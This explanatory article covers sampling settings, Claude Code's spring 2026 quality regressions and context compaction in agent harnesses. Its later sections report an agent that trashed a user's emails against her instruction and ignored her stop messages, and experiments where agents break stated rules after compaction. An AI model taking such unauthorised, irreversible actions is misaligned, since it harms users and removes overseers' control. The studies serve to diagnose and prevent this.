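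Runs can diverge even though temperature zero removes the random draw, because a coding agent may produce tens of thousands of tokens and a single near-tie between candidate tokens can send it to a different file. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which summarises the study, runs diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. The summary also reports that a tester needs about 9 runs to detect a gain of 2 percentage points and about 36 to detect a gain of 1 point. Many published gains are of this size, and the damage from the Claude fault may have been too.

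Temperature had a large effect on the success rate of one model and almost none on another. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1 and 20.4% at zero. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% at temperature 0.2 and 63.8% at zero, a difference well within random variation.

Other tests showed the same dependence on the model. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on engineering tasks at twelve temperatures between 0 and 1. Two Gemma 4 models scored about the same at every temperature, while gpt-oss:20b, which reasons before it answers, did better at higher temperatures. The paper still favored low temperatures overall, and one result at temperature 1 was 12 percentage points lower.

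Even researchers using the same model don't agree on a setting. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro at temperature 1, as the model's developers recommended. *SWE-Replay* (2026) ran it at 0.2 after finding that this worked best. Both teams tested coding agents based on the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent.

### Loops at low temperature

A low temperature could also trap an agent in a loop. An action that achieves nothing leaves the context almost unchanged, so the model will probably rank the same action first again, and the decoder will nearly always choose it. At a higher temperature, the agent is more likely to try something else.

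*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) produced such loops in a small network trained from scratch to find a path through a graph. Guessing at the main junction would be right 20% of the time. At temperature zero, the network looped between the start and the junction so often that it reached the goal in only 5.48% of cases. Higher temperatures made the loops much shorter, but accuracy stayed near 20% because the network had never learned which path was correct.

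Randomness is more useful when the harness can compare several attempts before acting. *Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling* (2026) drew several candidate actions at each step and combined them into one decision. This produced more accurate tool calls than greedy decoding, and a higher temperature helped because the correct call appeared among the candidates more often. The shop could do the same with its refund agent, but every step would require several model calls.

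### Can better sampling replace training?

All these settings work on one token at a time. Karan and Du (2025) argue in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the same weights can produce much better reasoning if the decoder considers whole answers. They mostly used base models, which are trained to predict text and have had little or no further training. They compared their method with reinforcement learning (RL), which changes the weights by rewarding correct answers.

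Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete answer to a power $\alpha$, so that probable answers become more probable still. Lowering the temperature to $1/\alpha$ does something similar to each token, but the two are not equivalent. The difference lies in the weight that each method gives to a possible next token, where the sums run over all the ways in which the answer could continue after it:

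$$w_{\text{temperature}} = \Big(\sum p\Big)^{\alpha} \qquad\qquad w_{\text{power}} = \sum p^{\alpha}$$

Suppose an answer can open in two ways. Opening A leads to one answer with a probability of 40%, and opening B leads to three answers with a probability of 20% each. With $\alpha = 2$, temperature sampling gives A a weight of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and B a weight of $0.6^2 = 0.36$, so it chooses B 69% of the time. Power sampling gives A the same weight but gives B $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$, so it favours A, the opening that leads to the most probable complete answer, and chooses it 57% of the time.

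Power sampling can therefore reverse the ranking of two next tokens, which temperature cannot do. But it preserves the model's ranking of complete answers, which comes from the weights and the context.

An exact calculation would have to cover every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it with a standard statistical method called Metropolis–Hastings. The decoder writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It then replaces the old version $x$ with the new version $x'$ with the following probability:

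$$A = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(x')^{\alpha}\; q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^{\alpha}\; q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

Here $q(x' \mid x)$ is the probability that a rewrite of $x$ produces $x'$. This term corrects for some texts being easier to reach by rewriting than others. The decoder repeats the step ten times for each block, with $\alpha = 4$. On a set of maths problems, the procedure generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

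The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent, show how the methods compare on three benchmarks.

| Method | Maths (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| RL on maths problems | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling came close to RL in maths and beat it in coding, without changing the weights. But low temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained in maths. The coding comparison also favours power sampling, because the RL used only maths problems. For another model, Phi-3.5-mini, this training lowered the coding score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so power sampling's 73.2% beat a model that training had made worse at coding.

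A year later, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested power sampling on newer models and harder problems. Power sampling added 2.35 to 3.5 points on MATH-500. The baseline already used a temperature of 0.6, which probably explains much of why these gains were smaller than Karan and Du's. On AIME, a much harder maths competition, power sampling gave no consistent improvement, and the RL-trained models stayed about 5 to 14 points ahead. It also raised the share of AIME answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%.

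Zhang and colleagues then looked for the choices that made the RL-trained model better. They ran it alongside its base model, Qwen3-4B, and compared the two models' top-ranked tokens at each position. They sampled from the base model except where the top-ranked tokens differed, and there they used the trained model's token. This happened at only about 4% of positions, yet the success rate on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%.

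Part of this gain might have come just from not sampling at those positions. To check, the researchers kept the same opening word, "Alright", and used the base model's top-ranked token wherever the models differed. The success rate was 14.7%. The other 3.7 points came from the trained model's different ranking of tokens, which temperature, top-k and top-p cannot reproduce.

Power sampling may still improve through versions that need less compute, such as the one in *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), which rewrites mostly where the model is uncertain. Other sampling methods can also get more from a base model. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that models solve different hard problems at different temperatures, and that base models sampled at several temperatures could match RL-trained ones.

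These experiments all concern single answers. Methods that rewrite earlier text face an extra difficulty with agents, whose actions can have effects outside the text. The refund agent can rewrite its reasoning repeatedly before it calls a tool, but once the shop has paid out £80, resampling can't reverse the payment.

### Which settings developers can still change

Developers who rent a leading model have lost much of their access to these settings. Anthropic removed it in stages, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, when it told developers to set either temperature or top-p, but not both. By Claude Opus 4.7, in 2026, it had removed temperature, top-p and top-k, according to OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many companies' models. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same change for Claude Sonnet 5. OpenRouter ignores the old settings for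 these models, so a developer who still sends a temperature of zero may wrongly believe it has an effect.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* documentation allows a temperature of 1 or a top-p of 0.99, but not both together, and no other values. The model does not support top-k. Developers can instead choose among five levels of reasoning effort, which partly replace these settings.

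OpenAI has also restricted access to the temperature setting. Its GPT-5 models of 2025 did not accept a temperature of zero, and *SWE-Doctor* (2026) reports that the interfaces for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini offered no temperature control. The study could still set the temperature to zero for three other models.

| Model | What developers could set |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Temperature or top-p, not both |
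| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Temperature, including zero |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 5 | None of the three |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Only the fixed values: temperature 1 or top-p 0.99 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | No temperature |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Temperature, with 1 recommended |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Temperature, including zero |

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own servers also runs the decoder, so they can set all three settings or write a new decoder. Karan and Du's method needs this kind of access because it compares the probabilities of whole texts.

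The restrictions may matter less to developers than the refund example suggests. Zhang and colleagues note that RL can make a model's probabilities much more concentrated, so sampling at temperature 1 may be less random in an RL-trained model than in a base model. But a shop that wants fewer stray escalations from Fable 5.1 can no longer lower the temperature. It has to change the context or the effort level, or have the harness check each action before carrying it out.

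## Claude Code in spring 2026: three product changes with the weights unchanged

Reasoning effort is one of the few settings that developers can still change on Anthropic's newest models. It had already caused problems in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude had become worse at programming. It forgot what it was doing, repeated itself and edited files without reading them. Some suspected that Anthropic was making Claude worse to save computing power.

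Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced the complaints to three changes in the harness. The Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork run on the same harness and had the same problems. Developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API used the same weights without the changes, and were unaffected. They form a rough comparison group, although Anthropic published no quality figures for either group.

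| Change | In effect | Models | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude seemed less intelligent |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| System prompt line capping the length of text | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

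### Lower reasoning effort

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, which Anthropic calls thinking, before it answers or calls a tool. These steps are ordinary tokens, produced by the same loop as the rest of the output. The effort level affects how many thinking tokens the model writes, how many files it reads, how often it runs tests and how much work it does before checking in with the user.

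The harness sends the effort level along with the prompt. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026), each model learns in training how to behave at each level, and then takes the level as another input. Effort therefore works more like an instruction in the context than like a sampling setting such as temperature.

Engineers can adjust an agent with the effort setting, but Anthropic's *Effort* documentation describes that setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". A model at low effort will still reason about a problem that is hard enough. A separate setting, the maximum number of output tokens, sets a hard limit and cuts the model off mid-sentence if necessary.

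When Opus 4.6 came to Claude Code in February, its default effort was high. The model sometimes reasoned so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, so the company made it the default and announced the change in a dialog box. Users could switch back with one command, but most stayed on medium, even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent. For most people, then, the company's default determined the effort level.

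On 7 April Anthropic reversed the change, calling it "the wrong tradeoff". Opus 4.7, released nine days later, had an even higher default in Claude Code, a new level between high and max. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* recommends this level for most coding.

Medium effort can be a reasonable default for some models. Anthropic's API now uses it for Opus 5.5, whereas Opus 5 defaults to high. The same level can also produce different amounts of reasoning in different models, as it does in Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5, so Anthropic advises developers to retest the levels whenever they change models.

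### The loss of earlier reasoning

Anthropic's servers cache the results for the context they have already processed so that they don't have to process it again on every call. They discard this cache after a period of inactivity, so when a user returns to an old session, they process the whole context again and charge the user for it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user returning to a session with 900,000 tokens in its context would use up a significant part of their allowance with the next message.

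On 26 March Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The harness was supposed to remove the old reasoning once and then go back to sending the full history. Because of a bug, it removed the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent lost even its reasoning from the current turn.

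The edited files and the agent's earlier messages and tool calls remained, but the reasons for the edits were no longer in the context. Suppose an agent is correcting a wrong total on an invoice. It considers changing a shared rounding function, works out that this would break the tax report, and adjusts the invoice code instead. Once the harness has deleted that reasoning, the agent finds an odd adjustment in the invoice code and a rounding function that looks wrong. It may investigate the tax report again, or it may change the rounding function and break the report.

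The bug also increased the processing each session needed, which the change was meant to reduce. Each deletion altered the context, so the stored results no longer matched and the servers had to reprocess more of it. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

Idle sessions, which the company called a corner case, were normal for some heavy users. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 sessions on his computer that he had left idle for an hour or more, after closing dozens of others. He estimated that he wrote more prompts in such sessions than in new ones.

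### A length limit written for Opus 4.7

The third change addressed a tendency that came from the weights: Opus 4.7 wrote much more than its predecessor. According to Anthropic, this made the model better at hard problems but used more tokens. Anthropic adapts the harness to each new model before release, and in this case it tried to reduce the wordiness through training, the product's display of reasoning and the system prompt. It added an instruction to the system prompt to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in the final reply, unless the task required more.

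Several weeks of internal tests showed no decline. After the complaints, Anthropic's engineers ran more ablations on the prompt with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 had received the line too, even though Anthropic wrote it to correct a habit of Opus 4.7.

Anthropic does not explain why a cap on prose would make code worse. Text between tool calls stays in the context, so shorter notes may have given the model less to build on later. The 3% is a rough figure, because the company names neither the evaluation nor the number of runs, and it says the line lowered quality in combination with other prompt changes. Testers can easily miss a drop this small because coding agents' results vary so much between identical runs.

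InfoQ also cites a Reddit user who reported that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after 20 April. The user wrote a script to counteract them and got better results, which InfoQ takes as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. However, the script targeted five problems at once, so its success doesn't show that the brevity instructions were to blame.

### Why the search took weeks

Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from the normal variation in user feedback. The changes affected different users at different times, which helps explain why the reports together looked like a vague and inconsistent decline. A user who had chosen high effort and always started new sessions would have noticed nothing before 16 April. Another who kept the default and returned to old sessions would have had one problem from 4 March, two from 26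 March, one from 7 April and none between 10 and 16 April.

Anthropic's employees were also using a different version of Claude Code from the public one. *what we can all learn from the claude code source* (2026), a blog post based on an examination of the source code, found that the internal version had a structurally different system prompt. An internal experiment with message queues made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. An unrelated change to the display of reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so testing the public version did not help much either.

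The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews as well as several kinds of tests. The bug arose from the interaction of Claude Code, the API and the model's reasoning feature, so a reviewer had to know about more than one of them to see it. Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the code and the other relevant repositories. The reviewer found the bug when running on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6.

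Users had little reason to trust Anthropic's account. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely responsible. It later said it had made some of the changes for their benefit.

### An outside audit of session logs

The most detailed outside evidence came from a complaint that Stella Laurenzo filed on GitHub in early April. According to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), Ben Vanik analyzed the data. Vanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), which Claude wrote from his logs, covers 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 session files between 30 January and 1 April.

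| | 30 Jan to 12 Feb | 13 Feb to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

InfoQ notes that these symptoms closely match the three causes in the postmortem, but the dates match less well. In the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of Anthropic's three changes, the agent was already reading only 2.8 files per edit. The lower default effort could explain the further fall to 1.7 by mid-March. The reasoning bug overlapped only with the last week of the logs, and the length limit came after the logs ended.

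Cherny offered an explanation for February in his reply to the audit on Hacker News. On 9 February, when Opus 4.6 launched, Claude Code switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason instead of working within a fixed budget. The weights therefore changed during the period the audit covers, and because the new model and adaptive thinking arrived together, we cannot use the logs to separate their effects. Vanik also went from running at most three sessions at a time in February to running between five and ten or more in March, on more projects.

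Vanik instead suspected a change in early March, when Claude Code stopped showing users the model's reasoning, and argued that this coincided with the decline. Cherny answered that the change affected only the display. The audit partly supports Cherny, because its estimate of reasoning length had already fallen by 67% in late February, before Anthropic hid any of the reasoning. The estimate is indirect, however, since it relies on the length of a signature attached to each block of reasoning. The signature's length correlated closely with the length of the text when both were visible.

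In the same thread, the audit's author objected that he had seen shallow reasoning even with effort set to maximum and adaptive thinking off. If those settings worked as intended, the lower default cannot explain his results. He believed that Anthropic was reducing reasoning when its servers were busy, and had hidden the reasoning text so that nobody would notice. Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models, though it told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Outsiders can't determine who is right without seeing how much reasoning the servers allowed.

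The postmortem therefore gives good evidence that three harness changes made Claude Code worse, but it probably doesn't explain everything users noticed. The evidence is strongest for the reasoning bug, because Anthropic found its mechanism in the code.

### How Anthropic tests prompt changes now

The company announced several changes to its engineering in April:

- More employees would use the exact public version of Claude Code.
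- Every change to the system prompt would go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and engineers would continue to test the effect of individual lines.
- New tools would make prompt changes easier to review and audit.
- Instructions meant for one model would go only to that model.
- Any change that might make Claude less capable would first run for a trial period and then reach users gradually.
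- The automated code reviewer would see related repositories as well as the code under review.

Three months later, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team described their practice in an interview, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). Each model now had its own system prompt, and a designated owner had to approve every change to it. When a code change caused an incident, the team added that change to the test cases for the automated reviewer.

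When Willison asked whether the team had complete confidence that a prompt edit improved the results, Wu said they did not. The team first tested whether Claude completed a programming task, but was adding tests for habits that annoy users, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. Vanik had written a script to check for this habit in March. Over 18 days, it caught 40 cases of Claude asking permission to continue.

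The team had also made a far larger prompt change than the one in April, deleting over 80% of the system prompt for its most advanced models with "no measurable loss" on coding evaluations, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). One deleted passage told Claude to write no code comments by default and to keep any comment to one short line. The new prompt tells it to match the surrounding code. Older models kept the full prompt because they had needed the stricter rules to avoid bad comments.

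However, Anthropic had also seen no decline in its first tests of the length limit, so the claim is only as reliable as the newer evaluations. Neither Wu nor Shihipar said how many harmful changes those evaluations had caught. Users can't easily check, because Anthropic did not publish Claude Code's system prompt, and Willison had to intercept the program's traffic to read it.

Meanwhile, human oversight of the harness has decreased. Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's view that nobody has a complete mental picture of the program. The team may now depend on the automated reviewer to find faults that span several systems, like the one of 26 March.

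## The OpenClaw inbox deletion: a rule lost when the history was summarised

The Claude Code bug deleted an agent's earlier reasoning but left the user's instructions in the context. A month before that bug, another agent lost an instruction while its harness was apparently working as designed. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using that agent through OpenClaw, an open-source harness that people install on their own computers and message through apps such as WhatsApp.

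### What Yue reported

Yue had tried the agent on a small test inbox for weeks. In February 2026 she pointed it at her real inbox and asked what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started clearing the inbox without asking her. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue wrote that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction".

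Her screenshot shows the agent running commands on her computer. A comment in one of them reads "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for emails on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote. She stopped the agent by killing every process on the machine, according to messages quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

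Yue then asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction. It replied that it did, that it had violated it, and that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. Her question had just restated the rule, so the model could have written the same reply whether or not the rule had been in its context earlier. The reply therefore doesn't disprove her explanation, though it seems to contradict it. Landymore rightly warns in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* against taking the agent at its word, and that applies to its confession as much as to its promise not to do it again.

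Yue's posts don't include the summary that OpenClaw wrote, so outsiders can't check that the rule was missing from it. Another possible cause is a leftover instruction to "be proactive". Yue had deleted every one she could find in the agent's files before the incident, but she told a commenter that she might have missed one, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) therefore attributes the lost-rule explanation to her. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* relays other people's stronger claim that the loss was almost guaranteed, because she had put the rule in the chat and not in the agent's memory file.

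### Why the stop messages failed

OpenClaw did have a stop command. The harness converted each incoming message to lower case and ended the run, without calling the model, if the whole message was "stop", "/stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". The old code, shown in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, would have treated "STOP OPENCLAW" as an ordinary message because of the second word. PC Gamer (2026) pointed out that Yue had never sent "stop" on its own.

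According to a copy of OpenClaw's documentation in openskynet, the default mode is "collect", in which the harness holds ordinary messages that arrive during a run and delivers them together afterwards. If Yue had kept that default, the model received none of her messages while it was clearing the inbox, so we can't tell whether it would have obeyed them.

A new version, dated 25 February in the release feed (OpenClaw, 2026), added "stop openclaw", "stop don't do anything" and similar stop phrases. The developers' first draft of the change included a test that "do not do that" would not stop the agent, but the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026) list it as a stop phrase. A message must still match a stop phrase exactly, presumably so that a request such as "stop archiving my receipts" doesn't end the run.

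OpenClaw has since changed the default so that new messages can reach the model during a run, but according to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, a message does not interrupt a tool call already in progress. That could matter in a case like Yue's, because another comment in her screenshot, "Keep looping until we clear everything old", suggests that a single command may have been removing many emails.

### How compaction works

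Reading an inbox fills the agent's context quickly, because the text of every email stays there. The details of compaction differ between harnesses, but it usually has four steps.

1. After each turn, the harness compares the length of the history $H$ with a threshold:

$$\ell(H) \geq \alpha L_{\max}$$

   Here $L_{\max}$ is the model's maximum context length. With a maximum of 200,000 tokens and $\alpha = 0.9$, compaction starts at 180,000.

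2. The harness sends the history to a model, usually the one that runs the agent, and asks for a summary of the work so far.
3. It builds a new context from the system prompt, the summary and, in some harnesses, the latest messages word for word.
4. It calls the model with this shorter context, and the agent continues.

OpenClaw's *Context Window & Compaction* (2026) describes the variant that keeps recent messages. Yue gave her instruction before the agent read the inbox, so the instruction would have been among the older text that OpenClaw summarised once the context was full.

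The summary's purpose makes this kind of loss likely. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lost in Context Compaction* that summarisers prioritise the task's objectives, current state and next steps, since the agent needs these to continue. The rule "Don't action until I tell you to" is none of these. While the agent is only reading emails, the rule has no visible effect on the work, so a summary without it can look complete.

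If the summary leaves out what an email said, the agent can open the email again, but a rule that the user typed once into the chat may exist nowhere else. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured how often summaries lose such rules in a coding agent. In one test, the agent had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and no code derived from the original or wrapped around it. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and by the tenth about two were missing. In real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

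Tests of the finished work can miss the loss of a rule during compaction, when the history is summarised. Salle and colleagues triggered compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed, even though GPT-5.4's history was compacted at least 15 times per run at the lowest threshold.

### The inbox incident in a simulation

Wang and colleagues also recreated Yue's situation. They gave an agent tools to list, read and delete emails, asked it to suggest deletions, and told it not to act until instructed. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletion.

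The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30. The summary kept the rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary lost the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the rule remained (8%).

When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened because a summary can change the task as well as omit the rule. In one session, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam. If the model then reads "don't act until I tell you to" followed by a request to continue, it gets conflicting signals. Such a change in the task could also explain why Yue's agent went from suggesting deletions to making them.

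### The Governance Decay experiment

The inbox simulation used one model and one rule, whereas *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine tasks. In each episode, the context begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Routine work follows, and then a request to do something the rule forbids, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. The agent has to answer with a single tool call. A program checks that call, for instance by reading the recipient's address, so no model has to judge whether the agent broke the rule.

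Chen defines the effect of compaction as a difference between two probabilities:

$$\Delta = v\big(M, [C(H); r]\big) - v\big(M, [H; r]\big)$$

Here $v$ is the probability that model $M$ breaks the rule, $H$ is the history that contains the rule, $C(H)$ is the compacted version of that history, and $r$ is the forbidden request. The model and the request are the same on both sides.

Each model did each task three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes, or 189 per condition. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a violation under three of the conditions.

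| Model | No rule given | Rule in view | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 47 | 0 | 30 |

No model broke the rule in any episode when the rule was visible to it. DeepSeek and Kimi broke it more often after compaction than when they had never received it. Chen suggests this is because the summary presents the forbidden request as ordinary pending work, but each rate is based on 27 episodes, so chance could also explain the gap. The overall effect of compaction is much more certain. In a larger run with five of the models, compaction raised the violation rate by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43).

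The 30% figure depends on the word limit for the summary, which Chen set low. In a separate test, as the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

### Testing whether the missing rule was the cause

Chen had a separate model check whether each summary still contained the rule. The agent never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where the summary contained it, but broke it in 38% of the 315 episodes where the summary did not. These figures cover five models and include episodes with text planted to make the summary omit the rule.

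This is still a correlation, because summaries that keep the rule might also be better in other ways that stop the agent from breaking it. To test this, Chen gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, and the model broke the rule 60% of the time. When Chen added the rule back to the same summary, violations fell to 0%. Only the rule had changed, so its absence must have caused the violations.

GLM also broke no rules when it received the full history of 5,900 tokens, which suggests that length wasn't the problem. But that history is far shorter than a full inbox, and models can overlook instructions in much longer contexts. The simulation by Wang and colleagues is better evidence, because its agent deleted nothing while the history grew to 100,000 tokens.

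A second experiment separated the model that writes the summary from the model that acts on it. Chen tried every pairing of three models on the five company rules, with 15 episodes per pairing. The table shows the percentage of violations.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

No model that acted on GLM's summaries broke the rule in more than 13% of episodes. GLM broke it in 53% of episodes when it worked from DeepSeek's or Claude's summaries, so its good score in the main experiment came from the summaries it wrote and not from being more cautious when it acted.

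I think Chen goes too far in concluding that violations follow the summariser and not the acting model. Averaged across the table, changing the summariser moves the violation rate by about 51 percentage points, and changing the acting model moves it by about 26. With DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on the acting model.

Chen also calls the failure a property of the harness, not the model. The harness decides when to compact, how long the summary may be and which model writes it. But GLM and DeepSeek wrote very different summaries in the same harness, so the summariser's weights matter too. An engineer could have a second model write the summaries, but Salle and colleagues found that summaries by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered some models' scores by up to 20 points on a test of reproducing research papers, but did not change others'.

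### Company rules and norms from training

Five of Chen's nine rules are arbitrary company policies, which a model has no reason to follow unless someone states them. The other four forbid things that models often refuse to do anyway because of their training. After compaction, violations rose by very different amounts in the two groups, measured in percentage points.

| Forbidden action | Kind of rule | Rise after compaction |
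|---|---|---|
| Sending an email in a language other than English | Company | 67 |
| Emailing someone outside the company | Company | 62 |
| Sending a status report by email | Company | 43 |
| Spending more than $100 | Company | 43 |
| Deploying outside the approved region | Company | 33 |
| Deleting a production database | Trained norm | 14 |
| Reading a secret login key | Trained norm | 10 |
| Disclosing a customer's social security number | Trained norm | 0 |
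| Switching off audit logs | Trained norm | 0 |

The average rise was 50 points for the company rules and 6 for the trained norms. Compaction changes the context but not the weights, so once a rule is gone, the model does whatever its training makes likely. It usually refuses a request for someone's social security number and often helps with an email to a lawyer.

Training gives only partial protection. The 14 points for the production database mean that agents tried to delete it in three of 21 episodes after compaction. A company can't put its own policies into a rented model's weights by writing them down, so those policies depend on the context more than any other rules do. An agent that regularly loses its employer's spending limit during compaction could show almost no problems on a safety test that covers only widely accepted norms.

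Yue's rule was closer to the company policies. Deleting emails is a normal task for an email assistant, so a model's training gives it little reason to refuse, though perhaps some reason to ask first. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, the agent deleted nothing in 47 of the 75 sessions that had lost the rule, either because it was cautious in this way or because a message that only said to continue wasn't enough to prompt a deletion.

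### Where the rule is placed

Chen also tested three models with the same company rules placed in different parts of the context before compacting it. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool. They did not rise when the rule was in the system message, because the harness kept that message and summarised the rest.

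The system prompt therefore has an advantage besides the priority that many models learn to give it. But only someone who can edit the prompt can use this advantage, and people tend to give instructions like Yue's mid-conversation.

The result for memory entries is compatible with the advice that Yue should have used a memory file, because whether a rule survives depends on how the harness loads it. The rule survives if the harness rereads the file and inserts it into every new context, but if the harness loads a note into the conversation only once, the next compaction can remove it.

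Other ways of shortening the history can be safer or more dangerous than a summary. In Chen's comparison, violations reached 38% when the harness cut off the oldest turns and 26% when it wrote a summary. They stayed at 0% when it kept the oldest turn, which contained the rule. Keeping the oldest turn would not protect a rule that the user gives an hour into the session. Chen also tested memory components from widely used agent frameworks, with 20 episodes each. One from Microsoft's AutoGen, which keeps only recent messages, dropped the rule every time, and DeepSeek then broke the rule in all 20 episodes.

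### Restoring the rule after each compaction

A harness can avoid the problem with what Chen calls constraint pinning. The harness copies each rule into a store that compaction doesn't touch, inserts the exact wording into every new context, and checks that it is there. With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule after compaction.

The pinned rule averaged about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a history of 10,000 tokens or more. Pinning didn't make the agents too cautious. Chen gave three models permitted versions of the same requests, such as emailing a colleague or buying something under the spending limit. The models completed 99% of these with the rule pinned, compared with 90% when it appeared only in the full history.

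Asking the summariser to look out for rules is simpler than extracting them in a separate step, but it works less well. When Wang and colleagues tried it, summaries of long chats still kept fewer than 40% of the rules. A separate step used only to extract the rules and attach them to the summary kept 90.3%.

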